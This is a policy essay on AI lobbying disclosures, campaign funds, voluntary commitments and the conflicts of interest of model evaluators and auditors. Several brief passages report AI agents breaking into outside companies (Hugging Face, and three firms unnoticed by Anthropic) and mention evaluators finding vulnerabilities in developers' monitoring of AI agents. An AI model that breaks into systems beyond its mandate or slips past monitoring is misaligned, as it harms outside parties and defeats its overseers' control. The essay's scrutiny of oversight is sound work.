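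OpenAI may have changed its position because it expected stricter rules anyway, after the government restricted model releases in June and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It may also have wanted the FRONTIER Act to stop states from imposing new obligations of their own on audits and incident reporting. But on 19 November, Representative Trahan's office released a summary of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast. If OpenAI still supports the audits under the revised bill, preemption probably wasn't its main reason.

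| | SB 1047 (2024) | Later state laws | Federal rules in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable | Supports SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Support; drafted its own bill |
| OpenAI | Oppose | Sought changes in how SB 53 applied; welcomed the RAISE Act | Supports the FRONTIER Act's audits, has not endorsed the whole bill |
| Google | Oppose | Did not endorse SB 53 before it passed | Signed the voluntary White House accord |
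| Meta | Oppose | Did not endorse SB 53 before it passed; then called it a positive step | Signed the voluntary White House accord |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose | Oppose; its founders helped fund a campaign against the RAISE Act's author | Supports light federal rules in place of state ones |
| CCIA | Oppose | Opposed Connecticut's SB 5 | Supports one national standard that overrides state laws |

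### What the lobbying disclosures contain

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to press reports. Both totals match the quarterly disclosures. Anthropic (2026) declared $1.56 million for January to March, and Quartz (2026) reports $1.97 million for April to June. For OpenAI, the Revolving Door Project reports $1.02 million for the first quarter, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports $1.2 million for the second.

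OpenAI's lobbying spending nearly doubled from the first half of 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives the comparison year as 2022, but OpenAI started lobbying only in 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Ithildin, an unsigned online dossier, lists $560,000 and $620,000 for the first two quarters of 2025, which makes the increase 88%. The 2025 PYMNTS article gives $1.8 million for the same six months, but that looks more like a full year's spending.

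| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| January to March 2026 | $1.56 million | $1.02 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| July to September 2026 | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

The first row comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the last from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Spending grew steeply from almost nothing. According to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, while Andreessen Horowitz registered that quarter and spent $120,000.

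Larger technology companies still spend more. Google spent $3.57 million in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports. These companies also lobby on other issues, such as privacy, trade and copyright, so we can't tell how much of the money was for AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) counts almost $130 million that Washington lobbyists received for AI-related work in 2025. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counts $41.8 million that 11 large companies and their trade groups spent on lobbying on all subjects in the first half of 2026. These totals measure different things, so we can't add them.

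Companies also count lobbying spending differently. Nvidia uses a definition from tax law, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying statute, so Infobae warns against exact comparisons. The statute covers only federal lobbying, so these figures exclude the money that OpenAI and Anthropic spent on SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even though states have passed most of the binding rules.

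A larger problem is that a company must disclose which topics it lobbied on, but not which position it took. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter names about fifteen bills, each with a phrase such as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". Another entry is "Artificial Intelligence Oversight", which could mean that Anthropic asked for more oversight or for less. The FRONTIER Act is not on the list, but Anthropic signed the report on 20 July, three days before the sponsors introduced the bill. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) also notes that a disclosed topic doesn't reveal support or opposition, and adds that the amount a company spent doesn't show that it got its way.

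The disclosures do show whom a company approached and when. In the first quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists contacted Congress and the White House. In the second, they also contacted the Treasury Department and the Commerce Department, which put export controls on Anthropic's models in June. That part of the increase may have had more to do with getting its products back on sale than with safety mandates. The first-quarter disclosure also lists new lobbyists who can get meetings, whatever the company's position, because they recently worked in government. They include a former White House liaison to the Senate and a House member's deputy chief of staff who had left in January 2026.

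OpenAI's lobbying topics for the third quarter were more specific and included cybersecurity assessments of its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information, according to Infobae. Antitrust protection is relevant to the competitors' commitment problem because developers that agree on precautions risk breaking competition law. It would help them coordinate on safety, but it could also help them coordinate on other things.

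Outside observers mostly assume that the industry's political spending is aimed at opposing regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times, according to PYMNTS, that the lobbying has been as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, went further and said that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. He was wrong about election spending, and the disclosures don't show whether he was right about lobbying.

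### Two campaign funds

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, on 12 February 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*). Anthropic later gave more, and its donations made up half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

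By the November election, Public First had spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which wanted more regulation, therefore spent more, although Leading the Future had announced commitments of $140 million. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

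It is hard to say which political activity counts as OpenAI's. The company says it is independent of Leading the Future, and the Brockmans donated their own money. But the Los Angeles Times mentions reports that OpenAI's global policy chief helped conceive the group. OpenAI had welcomed the RAISE Act, and six months later a fund with its president's money spent $8 million to defeat the Act's author, Bores, in a primary. A list of official company positions would omit that spending. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

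Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's rate is higher partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had little record on AI. Both networks focused mostly on primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's count of $50.7 million in primary spending, with only 5% of the networks' direct spending going to contested general elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also found that both networks had largely retreated from general elections.

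Campaign spending is a better guide than lobbying spending to which policies the industry wants, because the campaign funds state their aims, but it is a poor guide to what individual politicians will do. Leading the Future backed Jay Obernolte in his June primary, as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported, and in July he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which included compulsory audits. Backing him wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the bill also restricted state laws, and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* identifies national versus state rules as a main dispute between the committees. Leading the Future had less success with Byron Donalds, who came out in favour of state AI regulation after the fund had spent more than $2 million on advertisements in his race for governor of Florida.

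Voters would have learned little about any of this from the advertisements. One praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. Another repeated Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican supported by Public First who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. If such advertisements helped to elect supporters of AI evaluations, developers could gain votes in Congress for a mandate without increasing public support for it.

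In the clearest cases, demand for mandates came before Anthropic's money. Wiener wrote SB 1047 in 2024 and Manny Rutinel helped write Colorado's AI law, both well before Anthropic's gift. Both men later won seats in Congress with Public First's help, so the gift helped elect people who already wanted regulation. It may have done more to create demand among candidates without such a record, since they could see that a position on AI would attract money.

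### Capture through safety, or escape from rules

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had described his fear of the technology. Sacks mainly blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he thought was damaging start-ups. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen 2023) had made a similar charge, using Yandle's distinction between "Baptists", who support regulation on principle, and "bootleggers", who profit from it. It described the bootleggers as chief executives who wanted regulation to protect them from start-ups and open-source software.

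Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. He said Anthropic preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not acted. The law's main requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei said Anthropic had supported this exemption for smaller companies and had proposed an early version of it. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to want them harmed.

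This is a good answer to the charge that Sacks actually made. A company that wants to raise small rivals' costs should oppose exempting them, but Anthropic supported an exemption. CCIA's economist also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and no single company could plausibly have been behind most of that "frenzy." When Anthropic intervened over SB 1047, it asked for weaker enforcement.

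Amodei's reply doesn't rule out other motives. Anthropic already published a safety plan and tested its models, so SB 53 required it to change little, while a large competitor with looser practices would have had to change more. Anthropic also markets itself as the careful developer, so it benefits from any law that makes customers think about safety. Neither motive would make the law a bad one. Some smaller companies dislike regulation despite the exemptions. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found founders and investors delighted with the White House's hands-off approach in October 2026. They may expect to outgrow the thresholds, or may be thinking of other AI laws that have none.

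In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) make nearly the opposite accusation, arguing that technical claims about AI safety can benefit companies by steering officials away from binding law and towards voluntary standards that suit the companies. A developer might cite its evaluations as proof that it has the problem under control, then help write the standard that determines which evaluations count.

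The 17 AI policy experts whom Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) worried more about this second outcome. They were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. When asked how companies exert influence, they most often named agenda-setting, meaning control over which issues officials consider (15 of 17 interviews). They also named direct advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10) and the management of information (9). These are counts of opinions from before the current bills, and experts may overlook important channels. But agenda-setting leaves few traces in lobbying disclosures, which is another reason not to judge influence by how much companies report spending.

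If Sacks's charge is correct, a developer will push for binding rules that its rivals find hard to meet. If Yew and Judge's is correct, it will praise voluntary schemes for as long as it can and support a mandate only when one looks inevitable. OpenAI's behaviour until the summer of 2026 fits the second pattern fairly well. It opposed SB 1047, offered in March 2025 to cooperate with the government in exchange for regulatory relief, as Exame recalls, and then backed a voluntary testing order. Its support in September for compulsory audits is harder to interpret, because they might have looked inevitable by then, or the break-in might have changed some minds at OpenAI. Anthropic supported binding laws while they were still contested and paid to elect people who would pass more of them. This does not suggest that it wanted to avoid regulation, though it did want some of the rules to be milder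 than drafted.

### Whether companies keep their voluntary promises

Voluntary standards would be less of a way to avoid obligations if companies reliably met them. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight commitments, including outside testing of their models, that were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, most of them close to the original wording, and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had met.

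The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024, a year after the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, took the top six places with at least 60% each. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a trained model. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

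One commitment, on "third-party reporting", is much narrower than the incident reporting in current bills, though the two sound similar. Its two indicators were whether a company offered bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws in its systems, and whether its existing bounty programme covered AI. A company that paid outsiders for finding security holes could get full marks without ever telling the public about an accident of its own. Other indicators, such as testing by outsiders and publishing safety evaluation results, came closer to today's mandates.

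A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Companies had mostly not agreed to publish proof, and they have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their weights. But the public can't tell a company that secretly keeps its promise from one that ignores it, and the White House had set up no way to check. This is a reason for outside verification, whatever any evaluator or developer wants.

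The scores also give reason not to infer a company's lobbying from its conduct, or its conduct from its lobbying. OpenAI had the best record of visible compliance but opposed SB 1047 during the period the study covers. A company that already takes precautions may want its rivals to be required to take them too, but it may also want to remain free to stop taking them.

### What businesses tell regulators in writing

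Federal agencies often ask for written comments before they make a rule or publish guidance, and anyone can reply. Companies can send so much technical material that officials and other participants can't keep up, a danger the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called "information capture." In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in responses to 40 federal requests for comment on AI, from 10 agencies. They started with 13,698 comments and removed those shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns, and separate attachments, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

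Business comments had fewer citations than comments of the same length from other organisations. A business comment of typical length had about four. Comments from trade groups and coalitions had 1.7 times as many, those from government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses did, and more than half of the sources in business comments were websites.

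Trade groups are the most revealing comparison with businesses, because they usually represent the same companies. They cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did and government documents more than twice as often, but cited research no more often. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies write from experience and leave the legal argument to their associations. CCIA's economic and legal case for preemption would fit this explanation, but the study doesn't test it by tracking individual companies and their associations.

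Universities cited their own research far more than businesses did. It made up 40% of the research works universities cited, compared with 16% for businesses, although the researchers write in their discussion that business commenters most often refer to their own research. Of 779 commenters, 56% cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 included thirteen civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups or coalitions. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

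These results make it less likely that AI companies are overwhelming agencies with technical evidence in public comments, but they are less informative about evidence in general. The researchers counted sources without examining how commenters used them, and a website can be anything from a news story to a developer's detailed technical report, so the method may hide some of industry's best material. Removing attachments could have a similar effect. The researchers also did not record whether comments supported or opposed a rule, and they could not measure whether comments persuaded officials. Their description of businesses as advocates who narrow regulators' choices therefore goes beyond what a citation count can show.

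The study also doesn't separate out evaluators, because it sorts commenters by type of organisation. A nonprofit that tests models would probably count as civil society, and a company that sells audits as a business. Both might recommend more testing, but the averages would not show this or how many sources they cited. Tran and colleagues mention that companies can also reach officials through the press, lobbying and testimony to Congress, where industry has a much larger advantage and claims don't need citations.

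## Do evaluators and auditors promote the rules that would give them work?

In July 2024, critics of California's SB 1047 noticed that Dan Hendrycks, one of its main supporters, might profit from it. The bill would have made AI developers hire outside auditors. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI and whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security products. On 19 July, Pirate Wires (2024) wrote that Hendrycks could have a significant conflict of interest, because Gray Swan had launched that Tuesday with tools that seemed likely to provide the kind of data the audits would need.

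Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it had no position on the bill, was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and would not design its products to meet the bill's audit requirements. Hendrycks decided to give up his whole financial stake in the company and stay on as an unpaid adviser, which the company said was to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict".

The stake gave Hendrycks an interest in the bill, but it doesn't show why he supported it. CAIS's belief in extinction risk would have been reason enough to want audits. CAIS had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. According to the senior policy counsel of CAIS's lobbying arm, CAIS set up the arm partly because Senator Wiener had got in touch, so some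 of the initiative came from a legislator with no auditing business.

The value of Gray Swan's denial depended on what the company did later, because a company can change its products once a law creates customers for them. Hendrycks's divestment is better evidence, since he gave up something of value and could no longer gain from any sales the bill brought in. But he divested only after the criticism, so we can't infer from it why he first backed the bill. He later became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, for $12 a year and no equity (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*), so he seems to care more about influence than about money.

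Goldman also credits him with a big role in drafting the bill. CAIS would presumably have had the same effect on the text if Gray Swan had never existed. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so we can't see whether Gray Swan would have gained customers from it.

### What evaluators and others asked for

The demand for compulsory audits is older than most of the organisations that now test advanced models. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, at a time when AI audits mostly dealt with problems like bias in hiring software. The first of their six recommendations was to require the owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards. Only 56 respondents had ever taken part in an audit, 11 of them as a third party. The rest were mainly researchers and advocates, who might have gained influence from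 a mandate but had no audits to sell. The three researchers warn that their respondents may not represent auditors in general.

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. The consultation is useful because people with and without a stake in evaluations answered the same questions at the same time. The table shows some of the positions the agency recorded in *Required Evaluations* (2024).

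| Commenter | Position | Stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | It could be important to require tests for dangerous abilities in models far beyond those of the time | Its evaluation team did such tests, and became METR in December 2023 |
| GovAI | Require third-party audits of models and of developers' governance, before and after release | A research nonprofit |
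| Anthropic | Require red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave | A developer that would have to comply |
| BSA, a software trade group | Require impact assessments by the companies that build or use AI | Its members would assess themselves |
| OpenAI | Rely on voluntary commitments for pre-deployment testing | A developer that would have to comply |
| AFL-CIO, a federation of unions | Voluntary evaluations aren't enough | None in selling evaluations |
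| TechNet, a technology trade group | Too early to require independent audits | Its members would have to comply |

If evaluators behaved like doctors who recommend unnecessary treatment, we would expect them to ask for more testing than equally informed people who wouldn't do the testing. ARC asked for less than GovAI did. Its request was tentative and covered only models much more capable than any that then existed. The comment from the Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents accountancy firms' auditors, was also fairly mild, calling for standards and compliance monitoring in the public interest.

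A mandatory assessment rule may create little work for outside evaluators. Under BSA's position, its members would have done the assessments themselves. Commenters disagreed about the cost of audits. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a group that works on certification thought this modest compared with the cost of developing an AI system. Each view suited the organisation that held it, but both could be right, because the same sum would be trivial for OpenAI and serious for a start-up.

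NTIA supported required independent evaluations "where warranted". We can't tell whether any of ARC, GovAI or the unions persuaded it. But the unions' comment is evidence that compulsory evaluation had some support that didn't come from evaluators' business interests.

Some evaluators have been frank about how bad their tests are. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, worried in 2024 that lawmakers and executives were counting on safety tests that didn't exist yet, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. In Axios's *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* (February 2024), a senior EY executive said that the big accountancy firms saw business opportunities in AI audits, but that he didn't know technically how to certify an AI system. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026), Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research said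 that test results reveal little outside the specific settings of the test, and Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, called tests of several AI agents together "a mess."

This isn't how people usually sell a product. But candour can support a request for more money, and we would expect members of an instrument constituency to respond to a failed test with a deeper one. METR has partly done this. After arguing in January 2025 that tests before release weren't enough, it expanded into reviewing developers' risk reports and attacking their internal monitoring systems. In October 2026, METR also argued in its *Updates* for treating observability tools, which record what AI systems do, as security-critical infrastructure. Developers' own engineers would do much of that work, so METR is evidently willing to recommend precautions that mainly give work to other people.

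Evaluators can also shape demand by proposing definitions. Apollo Research asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to standardise terms such as "evaluation" and "red-teaming", and offered definitions from its own work. Officials who adopted an evaluator's definitions would partly adopt its idea of what a proper test involves. But shared definitions would also make it easier for customers to compare Apollo with its competitors.

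### Fathom and the market for verification

Fathom has done more than most evaluators to promote a law that would give them work, though it doesn't test models itself. It introduced its scheme for licensed private verifiers (IVOs) in June 2025. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC (2026) that Fathom helped draft language for the FRONTIER Act and provided technical expertise. The idea draws on earlier work by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets" in which developers pay government-licensed private regulators. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Fathom turned a related proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation.

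Freedman and Hadfield (2026) are open about wanting an industry. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, they write that the FRONTIER Act is important partly "because it creates a market" for independent oversight. They expect this market to attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, and they name METR, Apollo, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms among those that already have relevant expertise. They also promise that verifiers would check whether developers keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Voß and Simons found the same two kinds of promise, structural and functional, among advocates of emissions trading.

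But their main argument doesn't depend on the market. Nobody at Anthropic noticed when its models broke into three outside companies in 2026. The company found out months later, when it reviewed its records, and the public found out because Anthropic chose to publish. This is a good argument for outside scrutiny and a duty to report. As with Apollo's case for deeper access, though, a government team could also provide that scrutiny.

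Fathom (2024) started with $25 million from philanthropists it did not name in its announcement. It accepts no money from corporations, including AI developers. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but an individual donor could still own shares in an AI company or an evaluator, and outsiders can't check without the names.

Fathom would need technical staff to become a licensed verifier itself, and Freedman and Hadfield didn't include it among the organisations with the relevant expertise. So far its stake seems to be its reputation and the success of its main idea. If it applied for a licence under a law it had helped to draft, the conflict of interest would become much more serious.

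Fathom also makes grants. Kindora's *Fathom Ai Inc*, a page on a site that compiles grant data, lists $1 million for the Carnegie Endowment's AI programme and support for the Aspen Institute's technology work. Carnegie also published the survey of Californians' views on compulsory testing. The grant isn't evidence that Fathom paid for the survey or affected its results, but anyone who cites Fathom and Carnegie as separate supporters of testing should know about it.

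Fathom's potential customers have mostly accepted the plan. Anthropic endorsed California's two laws on IVOs and auditors in August 2026, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, which was too late to make much difference. Stigler thought a small occupation would struggle to win a licensing law against united employers. In California the largest employers were not united in opposition, so the case doesn't show whether evaluators could have got the laws passed by themselves.

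### Who wrote the case for frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, defines an audit in a way that excludes Apollo's pilot. Fifteen of its 48 authors belonged to organisations that might gain work, customers or standing from more audits. Six worked at METR, Apollo or Transluce, another nonprofit that tests models. Five, including the lead author, Miles Brundage, were at AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing. Two were at the AI Underwriting Company, one at Fathom and one at UL Solutions, a product-testing company. Most of the others, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, were at universities and research institutes.

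We shouldn't treat the paper as a joint demand from these organisations, because Brundage and colleagues state that its authors don't necessarily agree with every claim and don't speak for their employers. Their eight recommendations also contain less self-promotion than one might expect. None calls for a law requiring every frontier developer to have an audit. The closest is that governments should require audits when they buy AI systems.

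Some of the recommendations would help the authors' employers. Philanthropists, governments and developers would fund research on auditing and trials of more thorough audits, and government contracts would require explicit insurance for AI risks. Other recommendations would restrict auditors. A new body would set standards for them and could revoke their accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and staff would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. The waiting period would affect METR, which recently hired someone from Anthropic, and might have affected Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

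An established auditor might accept strict rules because they would keep out less qualified competitors, as Stigler found with licensing. But the paper also calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors, which would increase competition. It favors private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on government officials' expertise, and on this point the public interest is hard to separate from the auditors' interest.

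AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill that became SB 315, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From 2028, that law will require large developers to commission outside audits. Since AVERI exists to promote audits, its endorsement is weak evidence that they are needed.

More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluation. This seems to be the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which initially had over 100 signatures. The forum is an industry group, according to NPR, and its chair, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce and helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. The signatories ask developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as internal safety staff, which would create more opportunities for evaluators. But they also want evaluators to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest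 and to keep full editorial control, Jefferson Public Radio reports. A former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of a United Nations scientific panel on AI signed too. The letter is aimed at companies, so it is weak evidence that evaluators as a group want a legal mandate.

### Income from developers, donors and investors

Evaluators' reasons for wanting a mandate depend on where they get their money. METR, which had fewer than 50 full-time staff, announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, though donors may spread their commitments over several years. METR had earlier received funding through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects. The project raised about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to work on tests for dangerous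 abilities, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

METR, which evaluates models without pay, also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies, according to METR's *Why donate?*. It accepts free use of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, including for its engineering work, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR can evidently raise money without mandatory evaluations, so a legal right of access to models would probably benefit it more than fees would.

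Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, announced a $40 million investment a day before METR's announcement. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, which valued Vals at $400 million, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, so it is unlikely to have been betting on a safety mandate. Vals mostly tests how well models do professional work, and *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), Andreessen Horowitz's announcement, emphasises users who want to know whether a model is improving at the tasks they need. Vals's revenue had already reached eight times its total for 2025.

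Vals's growth shows that some evaluations can sell without a law. But in the spring of 2025, The Information found that corporate customers were slow to buy tools for checking whether AI output is accurate and safe. Companies that struggle to sell these tools have a reason to want compulsory testing. The tests may still have been useful despite weak sales, because a customer may not care about harm to other people.

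Anthropic is directly paying the large consulting firm Accenture to place staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, inside Anthropic to test safeguards. If every large developer had to have such evaluators, each would be a potential client for Accenture.

| Organisation | Money | Source | What a mandate might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About $71 million in commitments | Donors | A right of access that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill |
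| Vals AI | $40 million | Investors | More customers, if the law covered its kind of tests |
| Accenture | Fees for embedded staff | Anthropic | Similar contracts with other developers |
| Fathom | $25 million at its launch | Philanthropists | The adoption of its scheme |

We can't add these sums or use them to rank the organisations' interests, because METR's figure consists of promised donations, while investors bought part of Vals and expect a return. Accenture would profit most directly from a mandate, through more paid contracts, but CNBC's report doesn't show that it lobbied for a mandate.

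### Shared donors and personal ties

Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't need to sell tests, but their funding can make support for a mandate look broader than it is. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe might fund research on the danger, lobbying about it and tests to detect it, without making any money. A legislator who heard from all three recipients could easily mistake them for independent sources, although they might have received their grants because they shared the donor's view.

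Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS and Fathom's grants to Carnegie show that donors with strong views fund both research and advocacy groups, but not that one donor is behind the whole movement. A foundation could also fund evaluators and advocates because both were right about the risks.

The criticism became more personal after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate, and METR said it took no payment. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Critics also objected to ties between people at METR and effective altruism. Some White House officials and AI executives considered the established evaluators too close to the leading companies.

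METR replied that it takes no funding from those companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small, and that people from leading developers are well qualified to test their models. Patricia Paskov's career shows how small the community is. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which lists her and Brundage as authors, came out in January 2026, when she was at the University of Oxford. By September she was AVERI's director of standards.

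These replies address concerns about money fairly well, but concerns about friendship or shared beliefs much less well. The accusations also suggest opposite biases. An evaluator who believes that AI could kill everyone might exaggerate a danger, while one whose friends or spouse work with a developer might play it down. Someone with both connections could do either, so we can't tell from their connections alone whether their results are too alarming or too reassuring. Having evaluators without these ties repeat the tests would be more useful.

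### The pressure to go easy on developers

As Bauer-Kahan described, evaluators want developers to invite them back. Part of the reason is money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors have to wonder whether their business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list other ways evaluators can become dependent. An evaluator may get most of its contracts from one company, and its staff may hope for a job there or still own shares from a previous job. They cite studies of financial auditing in which such incentives biased auditors towards conclusions that managers liked.

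Costanza-Chock and colleagues define a third-party auditor as one that has no contract with the company it examines. Evaluators who test models before release usually need some agreement with the developer, so many of them aren't third parties by that definition. Audits commissioned by the company being examined were a problem before chatbots. HireVue, a company that screens job candidates, hired an outside auditor for its software and was then criticized for misrepresenting the results and for letting people read the report only if they agreed to keep it confidential.

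METR's work gives some evidence on how much these pressures matter. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Anthropic still let METR evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and METR published two more reviews of the company's risk reports by early November. In October METR also reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. So unwelcome findings didn't stop METR from getting more access, at least when they were of a kind that helps the developer fix something.

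There is less reason for confidence about evaluators with fewer donors and less standing. Even METR's list only includes findings that it published. Four developers gave METR access for a report on the risk that AI agents would act against the companies from inside. According to METR, the developers could decide which of their non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. This lets readers know about important gaps, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

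Developers' staff may be under pressure too. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public can't tell who is right. If employees are afraid to talk to evaluators, an evaluator could lose its best source of information even if no one asks it to change its report.

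Government evaluators don't have to worry about winning their next contract, but they can run into similar limits because public employment doesn't give them access or the power to delay a release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was unable to verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI had no obligation to follow the institute's advice.

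### Who should choose and pay evaluators?

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer. The developer is 90% likely to hire it again after a favourable report and 50% likely after a critical one. A critical report therefore costs the auditor 40% of $2 million in expected fees, or $800,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a solution has to make the auditor's future income independent of its conclusions.

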